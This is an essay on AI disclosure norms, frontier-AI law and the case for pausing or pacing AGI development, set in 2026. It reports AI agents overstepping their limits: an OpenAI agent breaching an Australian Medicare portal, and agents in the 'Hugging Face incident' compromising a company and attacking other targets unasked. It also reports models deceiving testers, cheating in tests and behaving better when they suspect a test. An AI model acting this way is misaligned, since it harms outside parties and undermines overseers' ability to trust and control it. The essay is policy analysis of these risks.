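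In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had promptly told the US government about their discoveries and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They also brought forward their switch to post-quantum encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

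| What | Who learned it |
|---|---|
| That the weaknesses exist | The US government first, then allies and some companies, then the public |
| How to protect against them | Everyone |
| Which algorithms they affect | The US government and some of those it briefed |
| How to find or exploit them | A restricted group |

This order was sensible. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then warn users. The encryption case was easier than most because the fix already existed. The US standards agency had published its main post-quantum standards in 2024, so people could protect themselves without learning how the attack worked.

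The secrecy about algorithms was incomplete. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed but couldn't give all the details. He still advised people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key encryption. His advice probably did more good than harm, since organisations need to replace those systems anyway. But it shows how quickly more of a partial secret gets out once several people have to act on it.

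The months of silence also had a drawback. In its notice, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. By the cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule, data is at risk if the years it must stay secret, plus the years needed to replace the encryption, exceed the years until someone can break that encryption. If medical records must stay private for 20 years, a hospital needs three years to switch, and the encryption will last ten, some records will be exposed for up to 13 years. If a five-month delay in the warning makes the hospital start switching five months later, the maximum exposure grows by five months. A delay could still be worthwhile if publishing sooner would have helped attackers more than waiting did.

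Telling only a government also carries a risk. The NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it may want to keep a weakness secret for its own use. It did this for years with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In 2017 an unknown group published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and criminals used it in an attack that disrupted hospitals across Britain. This time the agency did warn the public, sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei.

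### The reported request to pause, and Goldwasser's objection

The NSA may also have wanted less research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times account that the agency had asked both companies weeks earlier to stop this work, with any further research going to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei likewise reports that the administration asked for a pause, and that it's unclear whether every company agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. However, Barrett (2026) reported on December 8, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the agency disputed these accounts. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a request or a pause.

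Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing research in this way (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure and close coordination with security agencies, but she distinguishes being cautious about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust an encryption system because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, and Anthropic and OpenAI had their own reasons to cite her in their statement.

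History suggests she is right about containment in the long run, though secrecy can delay the spread of a discovery. British government mathematicians invented the main ideas of public-key encryption in secret in the early 1970s, and American academics found them independently within a few years. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, secret from 1974 until Israeli researchers rediscovered it in the late 1980s. The delays will probably be much shorter now that several companies have AI systems that can do this kind of mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third developer might not take long.

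Goldwasser's argument is weaker against a short pause. Research creates files that a spy can steal, and a company that hasn't yet secured them might reasonably stop for a few weeks. The case for a long pause is weak, because defenders would lose the chance to find further weaknesses while foreign researchers continued their work.

The same reasoning applies only partly to AGI. The public could respond to a warning about encryption by installing new software, but nobody has a similar remedy for a misaligned AGI. The most useful responses would be political, such as an order to stop training or an agreement with a rival, and those take longer than a software update. A developer should therefore give notice of AGI earlier than it would of a flaw in encryption, even though its evidence will be less certain.

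VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and broadly approves of the government's approach. It's reassuring that somebody with technical skill is checking the models, but this is close to the arrangement that worries Kokotajlo, in which a few executives and officials make the important decisions without voters knowing that the decisions are being made.

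### When the news is that a model has caused harm

OpenAI was much slower to inform the Australian government of a breach than it and Anthropic say they were to inform Washington. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't hear about it until September, Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

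Hardly any of the arguments for secrecy apply here. Telling Australian officials privately would have given rivals nothing useful and would not have helped anyone misuse the model. Early notice would have let them close the gap in their security, check what the agent had seen, and look for other intrusions. If OpenAI knew about the breach for most of that time, it should have told them at once. If it didn't know, its monitoring was inadequate for agents that could reach outside systems.

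The encryption findings were also easier to disclose because they showed how capable the companies' models were, and reporting them let the companies present themselves as responsible. The Medicare breach was simply embarrassing. A developer's willingness to report its discoveries is therefore poor evidence that it will report its failures, and a promise of openness should set a deadline for reporting each. A reasonable standard would be to tell the victim within a day or two of finding a breach, and to publish an account once the victim has had time to fix the problem.

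### What the law requires

In cases like this, data-protection laws typically require the organisation that holds the data to report the breach, but not the company whose software broke in. New laws on frontier AI apply to developers directly, but the public learns little about internal models through them.

| | What a developer must reveal about internal models | To whom | Time limit for reporting serious incidents |
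|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| European Union | That a model has passed, or will pass, a set amount of training computation, if it is meant for the European market | The European Commission | Between 2 and 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm |

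California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, but only when they release it to others. They send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these are exempt from its public records law.

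The Act's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, and deaths or injuries from a loss of control. The Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A breach abroad with minor direct effects, like the one in Australia, would probably not count. New York's RAISE Act follows California's closely but gives developers less time to report.

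Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, so notice can be due before training ends. But most of the Act's other duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so they largely don't apply to a model that its developer uses only for its own research. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, but they send their reports to the Commission and not to the public.

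A developer could therefore have AGI by Kokotajlo's definition, use it internally for months, and comply with all of these laws without telling the public that it exists. California officials might learn of it from a quarterly summary, if the developer's assessment made its importance clear. An employee might also disclose it. The California Act protects staff responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, but it doesn't give them similar protection if they tell a newspaper.

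## Whether to delay, and for how long

These laws mostly cover what a developer must report. The developer is still largely free to decide how long to wait before training, using or selling a stronger model, and waiting at each of these points protects people from a different risk.

### What a developer can hold back

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had waited at all three points. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei describing two of the delays. The company held back some new models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for them. It also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. In the third delay, Anthropic postponed a future model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six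 weeks, from November to January.

| What the developer delays | Main cost to the developer | Risks this reduces | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Sales, and customers who go elsewhere | Misuse by customers | Theft, and misbehaviour inside the company |
| Internal use | Slower research | Sabotage, escape and recursive self-improvement | Theft |
| Training a successor | A later model, and perhaps the lead | Every danger from the stronger model, until training starts | Dangers from existing models |
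| Progress at every developer (coordinated pacing) | Later profits, and less control over timing | The same dangers elsewhere, and the pressure to race | Developers that stay out or cheat |

A developer that holds back a release loses revenue but does not fall behind technically, because it can keep improving the model and use it to build the next one. This makes the delay easy to offer in a race, and weak evidence that the developer would ever give up its lead. The delay can also widen the gap between what the company has and what the public knows about.

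Holding back internal use sets a developer back more. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the difference. If AI explained all of it, a developer that spent six weeks on research with only the AI help of a year earlier would do three weeks' worth of work and fall three weeks behind. A developer would usually withhold only its newest model and keep using the previous one, so it would lose less time.

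Of these steps, only delaying training both prevents a more dangerous model from existing and can be done by a developer alone. Until the model is trained, spies can't steal its weights, but safety researchers can't study them either.

In coordinated pacing, developers slow down together so that none falls behind the others. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to two ways of doing this. Governments could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or they could block the training and deployment of stronger models until safety measures catch up. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards developers for making their models safer. Lifland prefers limiting computing power because it requires fewer disputed judgements about which models are safe, and he doubts that anyone can yet assess risk well enough to avoid such disputes.

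### What a lead can buy

Tan's model of going first includes a formula for what safety research achieves:

π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Here π is the chance that the AGI is aligned, τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment, and λ is how quickly the research produces results. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1 per month.

| Months of safety research | Chance that the AGI is aligned |
|---|---|
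| 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 45% |
| 9 | 59% |
| 12 | 70% |
| 24 | 91% |

Each month removes a little under a tenth of the remaining risk, so the early months help most.

Suppose a developer has done six months of this research and leads its nearest rival by three months. If it uses the whole lead for more research, it can deploy with a 59% chance of alignment instead of 45%. If it waits another three months, its own system's chance will rise to 70%, but a rival determined to deploy will already have done so. If that rival has done only six months of safety research, the first system deployed will have a 45% chance of alignment.

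Waiting longer can be the better choice if the rival might hold back. In this example, waiting the extra three months improves the overall chance of an aligned AGI as long as the rival has less than about a 43% chance of deploying in that time. A developer that shares its safety research can also justify waiting longer, because whatever the rival deploys should be less dangerous.

By coordinating, companies can gain more time than any of them has alone. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the American companies slowed down together, they could use their lead over China for safety research. The developer in the example would then have done 12 to 18 months of research, and its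 chance of alignment would be between 70% and 83%. To delay much longer, it would need China to slow down too.

### When waiting does not make AGI safer

Tan's formula assumes that "waiting is directly related to learning", as he acknowledges. But a developer that spends a six-month delay preparing its marketing will have a λ close to zero and be no safer at the end. In this model, doubling the speed of safety research has the same effect as doubling the time available for it, so a developer that doubles λ by putting more people and computing power into safety reaches 70% in six months rather than twelve.

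Staffing is therefore good evidence of whether a delay is serious. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves should speed up safety work and slow capability work. They probably won't increase λ in proportion to the number of people moved, since the newcomers have to learn the field first.

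More time may also help only up to a point. Suppose existing methods can't raise the chance of alignment above 60%, however long researchers apply them. Twelve months of work would then give 42% rather than 70%, and a second year would add only another 13 points. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence makes such a limit plausible. To get past it, the developer would need a new idea, and it can't plan when one will come.

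### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei thought slowing down made little sense when campaigners proposed it in 2023, because he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them another year or two before models became critically dangerous, and they spent that time on alignment.

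Two developments had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Then, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents compromised that company and attacked other targets without being asked to. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

Amodei was more worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable but no better aligned agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is too early to check this forecast, because that period doesn't begin until March 2027. Less severe incidents had already happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and Amodei urged every leading developer to act as though this incident had happened at its own company.

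This case for pacing has some tension in it, because if better models teach researchers more about alignment, a developer can always argue for training one more before slowing down. Amodei's answer depends on the danger growing faster than researchers' knowledge of alignment. The incident supports him, because the agents had already attacked real targets and researchers had plenty to learn from them without a stronger model.

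OpenAI's Pachocki had published a similar warning shortly before in an essay called "An Alien Mind", which Amodei cited. Axios quotes him as saying that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". His warning against scaling at maximum speed for "much longer" sets no deadline, so OpenAI could agree with it and still continue at that speed for another few months. On the day Pachocki published the essay, OpenAI announced that it had built its automated research intern, and two days later it revealed a model more powerful than the one it had just released.

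Critics could fairly object that Amodei's September plan didn't slow anyone down. Its only immediate commitment was to admit evaluators, which applied only to Anthropic and didn't limit how fast it could develop AI. The measures that would have limited speed all depended on rivals and governments, and the Trump administration refused to help. Amodei could still argue that evaluators had to come first, because developers can't trust each other to slow down unless someone checks.

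### How much capability a wait is worth

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This would need a law, but in the meantime Anthropic will try a shorter wait on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a 14-day wait after the company trains any model that "advances the frontier".

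METR's time horizons, which double about every 110 days, give a rough measure of the capability at stake. They grow by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days and 1.8 in 90 days. Suppose a developer's newest model can handle tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. Under the longer waiting period, the strongest model allowed to help build the next one would handle tasks of about 15 to 18 hours.

A 60-day wait would not necessarily delay AGI by 60 days. Lifland has modelled how long each measure would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

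| Measure | Growth in task length over the same time | Median delay in Lifland's model |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | 1.1 times | About 2 weeks for AI research and 4 weeks for white-collar work |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 1.3 times | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 60-to-90-day wait after each new model | 1.5 to 1.8 times | About 2 months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

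The 14-day wait achieves more than Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay because it applies repeatedly, while the pretraining delay happens once and the rest of Anthropic's research continues. By January its researchers will have found better methods, so the model they train may be stronger than the one they would have trained in November. Lifland thinks his estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low, and all his estimates are very uncertain. His estimate for the longest wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

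The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI, so waiting 14 days each time would delay that point by 84 days. He likens this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would give a delay of 12 to 18 months, much more than Lifland expects. The calculation assumes that nothing else moves forward during a wait, which Häggström acknowledges is generous.

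By either calculation, Anthropic's 14-day waits would provide only a small part of the extra year or two Amodei wanted. If the longer waits became law, they would provide most of that time by Häggström's method and much less by Lifland's.

### What OpenAI's delays achieved

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development. The pause can't have set it back far, since it released GPT-6 Astra in September and revealed a more powerful model a few days later. It is less clear what OpenAI did during the pause, though Axios reports that it was working on safeguards, including a policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, acknowledged that it had no such policy yet. Any company would want to find out what went wrong before running similar systems again, so the pause is weak evidence about whether OpenAI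 would wait for alignment to improve.

OpenAI's next delay was closer to a real sacrifice. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

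GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, at most about seven weeks after the shelved model's planned release. In the meantime Anthropic took first place on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI drew roughly level about a week later. OpenAI therefore lost some weeks of sales by delaying, but very little of its competitive position.

The delay may have been useful. In tests by the security startup Gray Swan, published in December as "Frontier Hazard Tracker", GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model tested. But outsiders can't compare it with GPT-6.1 Astra, so they can't tell how much the delay contributed to the low rate. A low rate of cheating also doesn't rule out the deception that reportedly worried OpenAI. Even so, OpenAI changed its release schedule because of a bad test result, and it didn't wait for its rivals to make the same promise.

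### Whether Anthropic's delay was costly

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, adding roughly $260 billion to the company's value, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise doesn't prove that investors reward caution. Nolan notes that rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated that weekend, and buyers may have taken them as a sign of how powerful its models were. They may also have thought that a six-week delay wouldn't affect profits.

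Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which the leaders are so close. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it was a delay at all, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its computing power for the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that faking a pause after such a public announcement would be outrageous enough for an employee to expose it. Embedded evaluators could give a better answer by comparing what Anthropic had planned to do with its chips in November with what it did.

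Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Extending it while OpenAI releases something better would be much stronger evidence of Anthropic's willingness to wait than the first six weeks of delay.

### Counting the people who die while waiting

A delay also postpones whatever good AGI would do. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures this loss in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a six-week delay might mean up to seven million preventable deaths. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make.

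His simplest calculation is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when:

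(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These thresholds are so high partly because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Someone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from extinction. Bostrom leaves that view for later work, but notes that his earlier research found this view could justify very long delays.

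Under Tan's formula, a developer should often delay its launch, even by Bostrom's standard. With λ at 0.1, a seventh month of safety research raises the chance of alignment by about five points. If a misaligned system would kill everyone, that month saves more than 400 million lives on average, while about five million people die during it. With Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, life expectancy is highest if the developer waits about 39 months, by which time the risk has fallen to 2%, but no developer in late 2026 has a lead nearly that long.

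Bostrom's calculations mostly favour delays of a few months to a few years. The longest waits make sense when safety research is fairly slow. Fast research soon removes the danger, so a long wait is unnecessary, while extremely slow research means that people die during the wait for little gain in safety. He expects research to go fastest in the weeks and months just after a developer reaches AGI, when researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. He therefore often favours "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before full deployment.

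This advice is risky for a developer in a close race. The developer needs a lead to pause at the end, and by then it may well have used up that lead or provoked its rivals. During the pause, its staff would be experimenting with a possibly misaligned AGI, and spies could try to steal it. Amodei's plan to slow down beforehand avoids some of this danger but gives researchers less time with the system that matters most.

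### Letting test results set the date

Bostrom also argues that a developer shouldn't fix its launch date in advance when it can learn about the danger from tests. In his example, the risk of catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, for an average of 50%. A system with a risk of r fails each test with probability r. If it passes one test, the estimated risk falls to about 20%, and after three passes it is about 9%, even without counting safety improvements made between tests. A failure raises the estimate, so the developer waits longer.

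The tests in this example are crude, and Bostrom points out that they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A real model might also behave better when it suspects a test, which would make passing much weaker evidence of safety. And testing is useful only if the people in charge will act on a failure, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Even a perfect test would not settle how much risk to accept. Old and seriously ill people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people, who can wait longer for a safer one. A developer that picks a date is choosing between these groups' interests, which is another reason for it not to choose alone.

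Bostrom lists many ways that a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If governments exempt national security, the work may move from companies to the military, with less public oversight. Hardware and algorithms may also keep improving, so that AI advances more suddenly and dangerously when the pause ends. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and the last is a good reason to restrict research as well as training runs.

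### The case for a very long halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much longer halt than Bostrom or Amodei proposes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that the ban would have no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest first using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could help the world prepare for it.

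Their book came out before Bostrom's paper but contains an answer to it. They think a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, including the patients waiting for a cure. If the risk is 99%, then on Bostrom's figures launching now would give people a life expectancy of 14 years, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that safety research will make the steady progress that Tan's formula describes. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive a failure to make AGI safe. Researchers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and methods that work on those may fail on stronger ones.

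Bostrom's model leads to their conclusion, never to launch, if the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it. They therefore disagree with him less about the value of a life than about how dangerous superintelligence is and whether more research would help. Neither question is settled. The high risk estimates from people who build these systems, such as Hubinger's, are far below 99%, but they are high enough to make a delay of several years worthwhile if research makes steady progress.

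### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that promises to pause even if its rivals don't may lose the race to a less careful one, but if it promises to pause only when they do, it may never have to pause.

Anthropic has moved towards making its promise to delay depend on its rivals. Its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead, but not necessarily if its rivals were close behind. No company had a clear lead in late 2026, so these terms committed Anthropic to very little.

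The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties the company's obligations to what a model can do. A model with "High" capability in areas such as biological weapons needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. However, the framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

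This exception could let the least careful company lower everyone else's standards. The duty to announce an adjustment is a useful protection, because the public would at least know about it.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. The commenter argues that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and only 60% when a rival does, stopping makes a good outcome less likely. This is the saviour premium again, so the argument depends on Anthropic judging its own safety correctly. It also assumes that a pause would not affect anyone else.

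Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He supports a proposal called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness. A leading company that stopped and explained why might persuade governments and rivals where another essay wouldn't. But if nobody followed, the frontier would have one fewer careful developer.

If two developers each promise to pause if the other does, both could carry on indefinitely, waiting for the other to go first. A developer could avoid this by pausing briefly whatever its rivals do, and extending the pause only if they stop too. With a three-month lead, for example, it could stop for six weeks, then for another six if evaluators confirmed that its rivals had stopped. If they hadn't, it would have risked about half its lead. In the earlier example, the first six weeks alone would raise its chance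 of alignment from 45% to 52%, provided it used them for safety research.
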